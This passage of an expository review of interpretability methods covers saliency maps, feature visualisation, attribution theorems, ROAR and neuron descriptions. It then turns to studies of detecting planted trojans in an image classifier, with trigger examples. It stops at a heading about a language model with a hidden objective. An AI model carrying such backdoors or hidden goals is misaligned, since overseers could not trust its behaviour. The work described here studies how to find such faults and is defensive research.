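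Feature visualisation has the same weakness. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) changed Inception-V1 so that the generated images for its output units showed whatever they wanted, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on real photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another classifier, ResNet-50, they made the images for all 512 units in a hidden layer nearly identical without any loss of accuracy. This is possible because generated images are so different from photographs that a simple classifier could tell the two apart 99.5% of the time.

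Geirhos and colleagues admit that this kind of manipulation may rarely be plausible in practice. They mainly wanted to know whether something similar happens in networks that nobody has tampered with. They generated an image for each output unit of an ordinary Inception-V1. We already know what these units mean because each stands for one class. If the image for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

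They measured this on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the generated images scored close to 0. A generated image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as to photographs of pizza or airplanes. The scores rose only in the last third of the network.

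This seems more worrying to me than the Mona Lisa, because it can happen without a dishonest developer. The gap extends into layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects. Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a generated image can have odd colours or textures and still show the right parts. The test covered one generation method and only output units, so we can't infer from it how hidden units would do. Newer methods such as VITAL, which adjusts images until earlier layers respond as they do to real pictures, should score higher, though a high score would partly result from how the images were made.

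Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what such images can guarantee. Suppose we know exactly which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. If we guess the midpoint for any other input, we will never be off by more than half the range. They show that for neural networks in general, no method of using the two images is guaranteed to do better. We can't even be sure whether a new activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest.

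The earlier comparison of h1 with the average of x1 and x2 shows why. If the inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, both units have their highest activation, 1, at (1,1) and their lowest, 0, at (0,0), so we can't use these two inputs to tell the units apart.

The proof is about guarantees, so it has to cover the worst case among units that fit the images. Units in a trained network may be more predictable. Guarantees are also possible if we know more about the unit, for example that its activation can't change quickly as the input changes. Researchers who also look at weak and moderate activations have more information than the proof assumes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to generate hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always combining it with real examples. They add that even this may not be safe against manipulation, because other researchers have shown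 that the real examples can be manipulated too.

### Which faults the two families share

Both kinds of explanation can reflect structure in the input rather than anything the model learned. Even when a network's weights are random, a saliency map can show the outline of a bird, and a sparse autoencoder can find directions for single words. These explanations look good because they describe something real that was already in the picture or text. Running the method on a random network reveals this problem, but inspecting the explanation or having a language model score it does not.

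LIME and feature visualisation have little else in common, but both depend on how a model responds to artificial inputs, which can differ from how it responds to real ones. Slack and Geirhos exploited this weakness.

Other faults are specific to particular methods. On ordinary photographs, the results of guided backpropagation did not depend on the weights, but those of the plain gradient did, so this fault does not count against scoring inputs in general. The problem with shifted inputs comes from treating zero as "absent". Among methods that explain units, the proof by Geirhos and colleagues applies to every method that uses a unit's extreme inputs alone, however realistic the images are, but not to ablation or to descriptions based on the whole range of activations.

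Unlike saliency maps, learned directions involve two networks, the model and the autoencoder, and either could be the source of what we see. A researcher needs to randomise the model to test whether the directions reflect its training, and also randomise parts of the autoencoder to test whether the directions had to be learned. Interventions help with the first question, since a random language model has no correct answers to change. They help less with the second. Korznikov and colleagues could edit Gemma's answers about cities fairly well using completely random directions. A successful edit therefore shows that the model uses the information, but not that it stores it along those particular directions.

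## Whether explanations predict what the model will do

An explanation can depend on what the model learned without helping its reader predict what the model will do next. A loan applicant who sees her feature scores wants to know what would happen if she paid off a debt, and an engineer who knows which units a network used wants to know what would happen if he removed one. A good explanation should let them predict the result, and researchers can check those predictions by changing the input or the network and running it again.

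### A network and its linear twin

The small network computes y = 4·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x1). Compare it with a network that only adds up its inputs:

y = 3·x1 + 2·x2

At (1,1), with a baseline of (0,0), integrated gradients and Shapley values give both networks the scores (3,2). The outputs are:

| Input | Small network | Linear twin |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 3 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 2 |
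| (1,1) | 5 | 5 |

Each score equals the drop in output when that input is turned off for the twin, but not for the small network. Suppose a bank approves every applicant whose output is at least 2. If an applicant with both inputs on then loses x1, the twin would still approve her loan, but the small network would reject it. Nobody could predict this difference from the scores, because they are the same for both networks. The gradient and occlusion do differ between the networks, with both giving (5,4) for the small network and (3,2) for the twin.

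### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem affects every method with two properties. The first is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. The second, linearity, concerns models in which the features don't interact:

f(x) = f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fp(xp)

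For such a model, each feature must get the score it would get if its own term were the whole model. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

Suppose the applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the model's output, and has only the scores to go on. Call her sensitivity the probability that she says "lower" when the output would fall, and her specificity the probability that she says "higher" when it would rise. If she ignores the scores and flips a coin, both are 0.5. If she always says "lower", they are 1 and 0. Either way they add up to 1, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the scores can't guarantee her anything better:

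specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Each term here is the worst case over all the models that behave in the way she is asking about.

The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes under consideration, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

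The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a single feature. Completeness then fixes the score as the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, so the score doesn't depend on the slope near the input. Take an input of 1, a baseline of 0 and two models:

A: f(x) = x

B: f(x) = 1.5·x up to x = 0.8, and 2 − x after that

Models A and B both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so x gets a score of 1 in each. But if x rises to 1.1, A's output rises to 1.1 and B's falls to 0.9. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both that behaviour and that score. Linearity extends this result to models with many features.

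A positive score therefore doesn't mean that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the feature has no effect. When the baseline for the small network has x1 on and x2 off, the Shapley value of x1 at (1,1) is 0, yet switching x1 off lowers the output from 5 to 0. Bilodeau and colleagues give a medical example of this mistake. In a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival results.

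### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about guarantees, so it covers the worst model a network could represent, but training might rarely produce such models. All the common methods describe a linear model correctly, for example.

Bilodeau and colleagues first respond to this with very simple models, f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the sign of the score at x = 1 gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time.

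Second, they tested ordinary trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range, then checked whether the feature's score had correctly predicted the direction of the change in output and whether the output would be unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all five methods were about as accurate as guessing.

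The results on tabular data are more damaging than those on images, because people do ask what would happen if their income changed a little. In the image experiments, each feature was a single pixel, but someone looking at a heatmap usually cares about a whole object or a watermark.

The theorem doesn't cover the gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. For a small enough change, the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. How small depends on the model, and the gradient alone isn't enough to determine it.

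A user who can run the model also has a simpler option, which is to try the change. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least ε when the feature moves by up to δ. With n random trials, she never reports an effect that isn't there, and she finds a real one with probability

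1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features. Trying the change is therefore the best way to answer a question about one or two features. Scores are more useful when there are too many possible changes to try, but their errors are also hardest to notice then.

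### Removing pixels and retraining

One way to test a heatmap is to delete the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far accuracy falls. But the network never saw images with missing pixels during training, so accuracy could fall for that reason alone.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested how much of a model's drop in accuracy on altered pictures comes from their unfamiliar look. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact pictures classified only 0.5% of the altered ones correctly. A new ResNet-50 trained on altered pictures classified 63.5% of them correctly, compared with 76.7% for a model trained and tested on intact pictures. So most of the drop came from the pictures' unfamiliar look, and the remaining 10% of the pixels held most of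 the information needed to classify them.

ROAR (remove and retrain) tests how well an explanation method finds informative pixels. It removes the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels that the method scores highest from every training and test picture, then trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. The further accuracy falls, the better the method did.

Hooker and colleagues first checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, with the useless features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the top features, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed all the useless features, 75% of the total.

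They then applied ROAR to ImageNet and to collections of bird and food photographs. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than removing pixels at random, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores from noisy copies of an image, didn't beat random removal either. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

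These results show that most of the methods were bad at finding the pixels a new network needs, but the methods may still have been right about the original network. Suppose x1 and x2 always have the same value in the data. If we remove x1, a retrained network can compute 5·x2 and lose no accuracy, so ROAR would rate x1 as unimportant. Yet the original small network outputs 0 when only x1 is turned off. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which is partly why they remove features in several steps.

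Neighbouring pixels in a photograph also duplicate each other, so a heatmap has to cover a whole region before removing the marked pixels lowers accuracy. The two successful variants tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the picture. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures. Grad-CAM, which makes coarse heatmaps, was among the best methods in that test, and integrated gradients did badly. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR. A good ROAR result may therefore be partly due to the shape of the heatmap.

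### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

The data scientists didn't mind if the scores had different sizes, because they knew that the methods use different scales. They cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures, including

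feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Rank agreement is stricter and counts a feature only if it has the same position in both lists.

One study compared six explanation methods on several models. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Another network used only seven features to predict whether COMPAS, a risk-scoring program used on criminal defendants, had rated a defendant as high or low risk. For that network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning they ranked the features in partly opposite orders. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored the same patches and had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

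On the tabular data, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. Han and colleagues had found the same division between methods that recover a linear model's weights and methods that return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. The two kinds measure different things, so some of the disagreement is harmless to a user who knows what each method measures.

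Many users apparently have no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. There is little guidance for them in the research literature. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted the measures into 41 groups and found no agreed standard.

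Methods can also agree with each other without being accurate. Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on the small network, but anyone who treats their scores as the effects of switching inputs off will be wrong about (0,1).

### Conclusions about other models and about the world

Researchers sometimes use scores to learn about the subject the model was trained on. *Signal or noise?* tested whether this is safe for networks that read electrocardiograms. Although the networks differed only in their random training seed and all performed well, the correlation between their heatmaps averaged only 0.52. The paper treats this as a conflict with implementation invariance, but that requirement applies only to networks with identical outputs for every input, and equally accurate networks can give different outputs. Each heatmap may be correct for its own network, but a doctor who wants to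 know which part of the heartbeat matters for a diagnosis shouldn't rely on heatmaps from just one.

A score that correctly describes the model can also mislead people about the world. Suppose a blood test reads too high on hot days. A good model will subtract the effect of temperature, so temperature gets a nonzero score even though it has nothing to do with the disease. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and several other methods give nonzero scores to variables like this. Someone who wants to predict the model's output needs to know that it uses temperature, but a doctor might wrongly conclude from the score that temperature is related to the disease.

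### Selective units and important units

An engineer who finds a unit that responds only to dogs will probably expect the network to need it for recognising dogs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this expectation on several image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They measured each unit's class selectivity, which is high if the unit's activation differs a lot between classes, and then ablated the unit to see how much accuracy fell.

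Selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's importance. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was −0.43, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) adds that ablating a single neuron usually had little effect, and that the critical neurons were as likely to have unclear responses as clear ones.

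Ablating units one at a time can miss important units if others do the same job. Suppose the small network had a second copy of h1 and the output used whichever copy was larger. Ablating either copy alone would not change the output, but ablating both would lower it by 4 at (1,1). *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a follow-up that confirmed the result for single units but found selectivity mildly beneficial when several units were ablated together.

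Brains have backups of this kind too. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a brain region that mice use to prepare a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the region in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both, the activity didn't recover before the movement was due. Similarly, after researchers ablate an attention head in a language model, later parts of the model can make up for some of the loss, and the amount varies from input to input.

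Ablation also can't show whether a network had to learn selective units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a penalty for selectivity to the training objective. In a later study, they found that reducing selectivity made networks better at handling corrupted images.

The effect of ablating a selective unit also depends on what the unit is selective for. *Selectivity considered harmful* cites work by Ukita in which ablating units that responded strongly to edges at a particular angle did more damage than ablating less selective ones. Bau, Zhu and colleagues found that units important for many kinds of scene tended to match a recognisable concept. A clear response may therefore be worth investigating, but the engineer still has to ablate the unit, both alone and together with similar ones, to learn whether the network depends on it.

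### Errors in descriptions of neurons

A written description of a neuron can predict activation when the neuron is inactive (a false positive) or leave out cases in which it activates (a false negative). In the small network, describing h1 as "active when x1 is on" gives a false positive at (1,0), and describing h2 as "active when both inputs are on" gives a false negative at the same input.

One well-chosen text doesn't reveal an explanation's false positives or false negatives. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) shows a GPT-2 neuron that GPT-4 described as responding to citations, and a citation that activates it. We would need to test the neuron on other citations to find false positives, and on text without citations to find false negatives. The high error rates in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, mentioned earlier, come from a test that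 counts both kinds of error.

The causal test in the same paper treats a description as a claim that the neuron carries the concept to the output. We can use patching to run a similar test of the claim that h1 carries the information that x1 is on. For the input (1,1), we replace h1 with its value at (0,1), which is 0. If the claim were complete, the output should fall to 0, its value at (0,1). It falls only to 1, because h2 still reflects that x1 is on.

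GPT-4's descriptions did badly on the causal test too. The descriptions could be wrong, or other neurons could carry the same information, as h2 does here. Either way, an engineer who edits one of these neurons shouldn't expect the model's handling of the concept to change.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one explanation may predict every tested output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check nearly every possible explanation.

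They tested the two usual ways of finding a mechanism. The first looks for a circuit that behaves like the whole network and then interprets its neurons. Its standard is

circuit error = 1 − (share of inputs on which the circuit and the network give the same output)

In the second method, researchers start with a possible algorithm and look for neurons that implement it. They change one of the algorithm's intermediate values, make the matching change to the neurons, and check whether the algorithm and the network still give the same output. If the outputs always agree, the match is perfect.

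One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is on. There are several ways to compute this, for example:

(x1 or x2) and not (x1 and x2)

(x1 and not x2) or (x2 and not x1)

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with zero error, each with an average of 536 consistent interpretations. With the second approach, they tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in a total of 159 different places.

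Part of the reason is that a neuron's activations can fit more than one description. For example, a neuron that computes x1 + x2 has an activation of 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when only one is on and 2 when both are on. If we count activations above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes "or", but with a threshold of 1.5 it computes "and". The rest of the explanation has to be consistent with the description we choose.

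The raw counts exaggerate the problem somewhat, since two circuits count as different even if they differ by only one connection. But when two different algorithms each have a perfect match in the same network, it is hard to tell which one the network uses.

Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Those layers were only three neurons wide, so this is weak evidence about large language models. The researchers accept that the problem might disappear in such models, but think that anyone who expects this should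 show why.

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and cite an earlier dispute in which it came up. Makelov and colleagues had warned that some interventions activate pathways the model doesn't normally use, and Wu and colleagues answered, in part, that explanations found this way still predict and control behaviour. This is a good defence for an engineer who only wants to change an output, but it is less helpful for predicting what the model will do on an unfamiliar input, because two explanations that have matched on every test so far may give different predictions there.

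The other possibility is to set stricter requirements for explanations. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues think it would help if an explanation had to account for the whole network and give a causal reason for each part it leaves out. They also recommend judging explanations by several criteria. But they leave open whether a unique explanation is achievable, and point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

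Hu and colleagues propose a general procedure for reasoning about mechanisms that could narrow the choice between explanations. Researchers would state what operation a component performs, work out what competing explanations predict, and then choose interventions for which those predictions differ. For the XOR network, this could mean changing neurons included in one explanation but not the other. The procedure can't separate explanations that predict the same result for every possible intervention, but choosing between those wouldn't change what anyone can predict.

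They also recommend looking for what stays the same across training runs and models, and cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent while the components that carried it out changed. This is encouraging, but a researcher who looks for the same algorithm in every network may keep finding it even if others would fit equally well. Researchers therefore need to test rival algorithms on the same networks.

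### Which predictions each family supports

Input scores support predictions about the kind of change that produced them. Occlusion scores of (5,4) correctly predict what the small network does when either input is turned off alone. But adding the scores to predict the effect of turning both off gives an output of −4, when the actual output is 0. The gradient supports predictions about very small changes. Integrated gradients and Shapley values account for the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline, and a user needs further evidence about the model before using them to predict anything else.

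Scores for internal units have the same limits. The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues treats the model as a function of whatever is being scored, so it should also apply to complete and linear scores for a hidden layer if the later layers are complex enough. An ablation score measures the effect of turning off one unit alone.

A description of what the units compute can support broader predictions. If we know that h1 detects both inputs together and adds 4, and that h2 copies x1 and adds 1, we can work out the output for all four input combinations without running the network. The best example so far in a real network is the experiment where swapping Texas for California made Claude answer "Sacramento". But that prediction concerned a single step in one prompt, and tests of GPT-4's descriptions show that plausible accounts of units often fail on new text. For now, descriptions of units are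 mostly useful for suggesting predictions to test. An applicant who wants to know the effect of paying off a debt will get a better answer if the bank runs the model again with the smaller figure.

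## Whether explanations help people find faults

Another way to judge an explanation is by what someone can do with it. For example, an engineer at a bank might want to find the faults in a loan model before it turns down the wrong applicants. If she studies a correct explanation and still misses the faults, the explanation hasn't helped her.

To test whether explanations help people find faults, researchers plant a fault in a network, give people an explanation, and count how many find the fault. They plant one because the test requires a fault whose cause is known, and nobody has a complete list of the faults in an ordinary network.

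We can plant a fault in the small network by adding a third input and a third neuron, h3 = ReLU(x3):

y = 4·h1 + h2 + 10·h3

Suppose x3 is off in all the data we have. The network then gives the same outputs as before, so testing it on that data won't reveal the fault. Input scores won't reveal it either. At (1,1,0), occlusion replaces x3 with the 0 it already has, so x3 gets a score of 0. Looking for the examples that activate h3 most also fails, because h3 is zero for every example. But if we start from small positive values and build an input that maximises the output, x3 soon stands out, because raising it increases the output by 10 per unit. To find this fault, a method has to go beyond the available data, and methods in either family can fail to do so.

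### Twelve faults in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 and tested methods from both families on them. Each fault was a trojan, which means that a particular trigger in the picture makes the network give a wrong answer chosen in advance. There were four faults of each kind:

| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
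|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | A smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style of the whole picture | The look of elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| Object that occurs naturally | A fork gives "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

To plant a patch, the researchers pasted it into one in every 3,000 training pictures and changed the labels of those pictures. For the natural objects, they left the pictures unaltered and relabelled some that already contained the object, about one in 1,500. Half of the patch and style triggers worked on any picture, and the rest worked on only one class. For example, a green star made the network classify wallets as orangutans. The network's accuracy on normal pictures was only 2.9 percentage points lower afterwards, so an engineer who looked at accuracy alone might not suspect anything.

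### Heatmaps of the planted patches

Casper and colleagues tested 16 input-scoring methods, including the gradient, integrated gradients, LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion. They used only the patch faults and gave each method 100 pictures that contained a patch. The patch caused the wrong answer, so a good heatmap should highlight it. They measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each heatmap and a map with 1 where the patch was and 0 elsewhere. For comparison, they scored an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

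Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, both on the ResNet-50 and on a second network, VGG-19. Five other methods, including the gradient and LIME, did somewhat better than the edge detector on average, and the rest did not. Occlusion may have done well partly because the task suited it, since it covers one region at a time and each patch filled one region. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion is known to work poorly for very small features, very large ones, and sets of features that act together.

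These results are worse for heatmaps than they seem, because the methods were given pictures that contained the trigger. An engineer who already has a picture of a wallet with a green star on it, labelled "orangutan", might guess the cause without a heatmap. But the results may also understate how useful the methods are, because nobody looked at the heatmaps. A blurry heatmap centred on the star could have a low correlation and still lead a person to the right answer. On the project's website, Casper and colleagues say that a weak result against the edge detector doesn't necessarily make a method useless.

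### Pictures that reveal the trigger

The second half of the experiment used methods that build pictures from scratch, without access to pictures chosen for containing the trigger. Seven of these methods came from earlier work. Four were versions of feature visualisation, two targeting neurons in the last hidden layer and two targeting the output unit for the wrong answer, such as "bullfrog". The other three also targeted the output. TABOR tries to reconstruct a trojan's trigger. The adversarial patch method adjusts the pixels of a small patch until pasting it into photographs produces the wrong answer. The third method does the same with a patch drawn by an image generator, which keeps the patch looking more like a real object.

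Casper and colleagues added two variants of this last method. The first retrains the generator to produce many such patches. The second, SNAFUE, takes the generated patches and looks for natural pictures that cause similar activations in the network's last hidden layer. SNAFUE therefore uses internal units to search, but it reports pictures that change the output.

For each method, 100 participants saw ten images per fault and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 saw the images from all nine methods together. The table gives the average share of correct answers for each kind of fault.

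| Method | Target | Patch | Style | Natural object | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Output | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualisation, Fourier version | Hidden neurons | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, Fourier version | Output | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, CPPN version | Hidden neurons | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Feature visualisation, CPPN version | Output | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
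| Adversarial patch | Output | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Generator, one patch at a time | Output | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Generator, retrained | Output | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | Output | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | Both | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The Fourier version, which builds the image out of wave patterns, was no better than guessing. The CPPN version, which uses a small network to draw the image, was among the better methods when aimed at the output.

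The two CPPN rows give the fairest comparison between hidden neurons and the output, because only the target differs. People found the trigger 24% of the time with pictures of hidden neurons and 37% of the time with pictures of the output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, so no single neuron shows it clearly. They also suggest that pictures of many neurons distract people with things unrelated to the fault.

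The way they chose the neurons may also have affected the result. They ran ordinary validation pictures through the network, doubled each neuron's activation in turn, and kept the ten whose doubling most raised the wrong answer's score on average. In the small network, this procedure would miss h3, which is zero on ordinary data and stays zero when doubled. For the same reason, it would be unlikely to select a neuron that responds mainly to a rare trigger. So the result is good evidence against this way of using hidden neurons to find faults, but weaker evidence against using hidden neurons in general.

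The averages also hide how much the results varied. With the CPPN pictures of the output, 97% of people identified the smiley emoji and 1% the strawberry. 98% of people found the fork with one of the two generator methods, but only 1% did with the other, though the methods are closely related. An engineer can't know beforehand which method will work on her fault. Using all nine together is sensible, although the success rate of 49% was not significantly better than the 47% for the best single method.

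The faults that fooled the network more often tended to be harder for people to find. Natural objects fooled it least often, and the best methods revealed them about four times in five. Style triggers almost always fooled it, and no method reliably revealed any of them. This may be because a style covers the whole picture, while most of these methods draw objects. The question format may also have contributed, since the answer options were words for natural objects and pictures for the other faults.

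Multiple-choice questions can also make a useless picture look informative. TABOR's images for the jellybean style looked like noise, yet 45% of people chose the right answer. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise looked more like jellybeans than like the other options. With 12 faults in one network, a few coincidences like this can noticeably shift a method's average.

### Four secret faults

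The network also had four faults triggered by natural objects, which Casper and colleagues kept secret and used in a competition the following year. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. A spoon made the network output "lawn mower", a carrot "drum", a chair "coho salmon" and a potted plant "punching bag". Entrants could use any method to find the triggers and had to name them without a list of options, which is closer to what an engineer would have to do.

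Two of the five entries found all four faults, two found three, and one, which used SNAFUE, found only the spoon. One of the two that found all four, by Yun and colleagues, improved on the retrained generator and also set a new record on the 12 original faults. The other, Nicolson's TextCAVs, used directions in the network's activations.

TextCAVs starts with a word, such as "carrot". A separate model that links text to images, CLIP, turns the word into a list of numbers, and a linear layer turns that list into a direction v in the activations of the network under study. The method then measures how the score for a class changes along the direction:

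sensitivity = v · ∂(class score)/∂(activations)

The method does this for a long list of words, once for the faulty network and once for a clean one, and ranks the words by the difference. In the small network, the direction for "x3 is on" is the axis of h3. Moving along it changes the output by 10 per unit in the faulty version and by 0 in the clean one. The method finds this difference even at (1,1,0), where h3 is inactive, because the direction comes from a word and doesn't require an example with x3 on.

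This shows that internal units can help people find a fault that doesn't appear in any available picture. Earlier pictures of hidden neurons had left this in doubt. But both perfect entries also compared the faulty network with a clean one. This comparison is realistic if an engineer suspects that someone tampered with a public model and can download the original. If the fault comes from the data or the training method, she has no clean version to compare.

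Style triggers remained difficult for all the entries. Casper and colleagues think that current techniques may be unable to show a style clearly, or that people may be unable to recognise one from the pictures.

### Heatmaps and unknown cues

In the black-border study by Achtibat and colleagues, participants knew which cue to look for. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) covers the more common situation, in which the user doesn't know what the misleading cue might be. The researchers added cues to training pictures, made sure the resulting models relied on them, and then tested heatmaps, concept-based explanations, and methods that point to influential training examples.

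None of these worked well when the user did not know the cue. They did worst with cues that aren't visible objects, such as a blurred background, much as the methods in the trojan experiment failed on style triggers. Heatmaps also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a cue when it didn't. An engineer who acts on this kind of error will spend time repairing something that works.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heatmaps help people learn how a classifier behaves. Their 1,150 participants studied a classifier's answers, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its answers for new pictures. Some heatmap methods helped people recognise that a classifier was biased, and some helped them learn how a classifier told apart leaves that only an expert could identify. But heatmaps did not help people understand why a classifier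 made mistakes on ImageNet photographs.

The difference may arise because a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the network's output. If a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow behind them, the heatmap reveals the fault by highlighting the snow. But a heatmap looks normal when a classifier confuses two breeds of dog while using the right part of the animal.

People can also miss faults by generalising from too few examples. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) observe in *ExSum* that people usually form an informal understanding of a model from a handful of local explanations, and that researchers often neglect to check whether this understanding is reliable. In two applications, their method of summarising explanations revealed properties of the models that a user could easily overlook. If an engineer looks at ten heatmaps and sees nothing wrong, the model may still have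 faults that affect other predictions.

### Whether people can read hidden units

A person has to understand what a hidden unit responds to before they can use it to find a fault. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) measured this understanding in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw either generated images for a unit or photographs that activated it strongly, then said which of two new photographs would activate it more.

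People answered correctly 82% of the time with generated images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Generated images were therefore informative, but the simpler method of showing photographs worked better in this test. Generated images can still be useful in cases like the trojan experiment. If no photograph in the collection contains the trigger, there is no strong example to show, and a generated image is one of the few alternatives.

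Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the same kind of task to test whether larger and newer vision models have units that are easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* compares nine models using more than 130,000 responses. Neither a larger model nor a larger training set made the units easier to understand, and none of the newer models improved on GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. Someone looking for faults in a current model therefore can't assume that its units are easier to understand because it is more accurate.

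More realistic images may help. Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL, their method for generating such images, on 58 people. In one task, participants saw only a generated image for a class and described it in their own words. The median similarity between their descriptions and the correct name was over 0.2 higher for VITAL than for other methods, on a scale with a maximum of 1. In another task, participants rated how well an image for a hidden neuron matched photographs that activated it, and VITAL again did much better than its competitor. This task somewhat favours VITAL, which builds each image to share the statistics of such photographs.

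These studies measure whether people can interpret a unit, which is only part of finding a fault. Görgün and colleagues give an example of the next step. When they visualised the three neurons most relevant to the class "pineapple", they found neurons that seemed to detect collections of fruit. Many of the training pictures show pineapples among other fruit, so the researchers took this as a sign that the network had learned the wrong thing. They would still have to test the network on a picture of a pineapple alone to find out whether it misclassifies it.

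### A language model with a hidden objective

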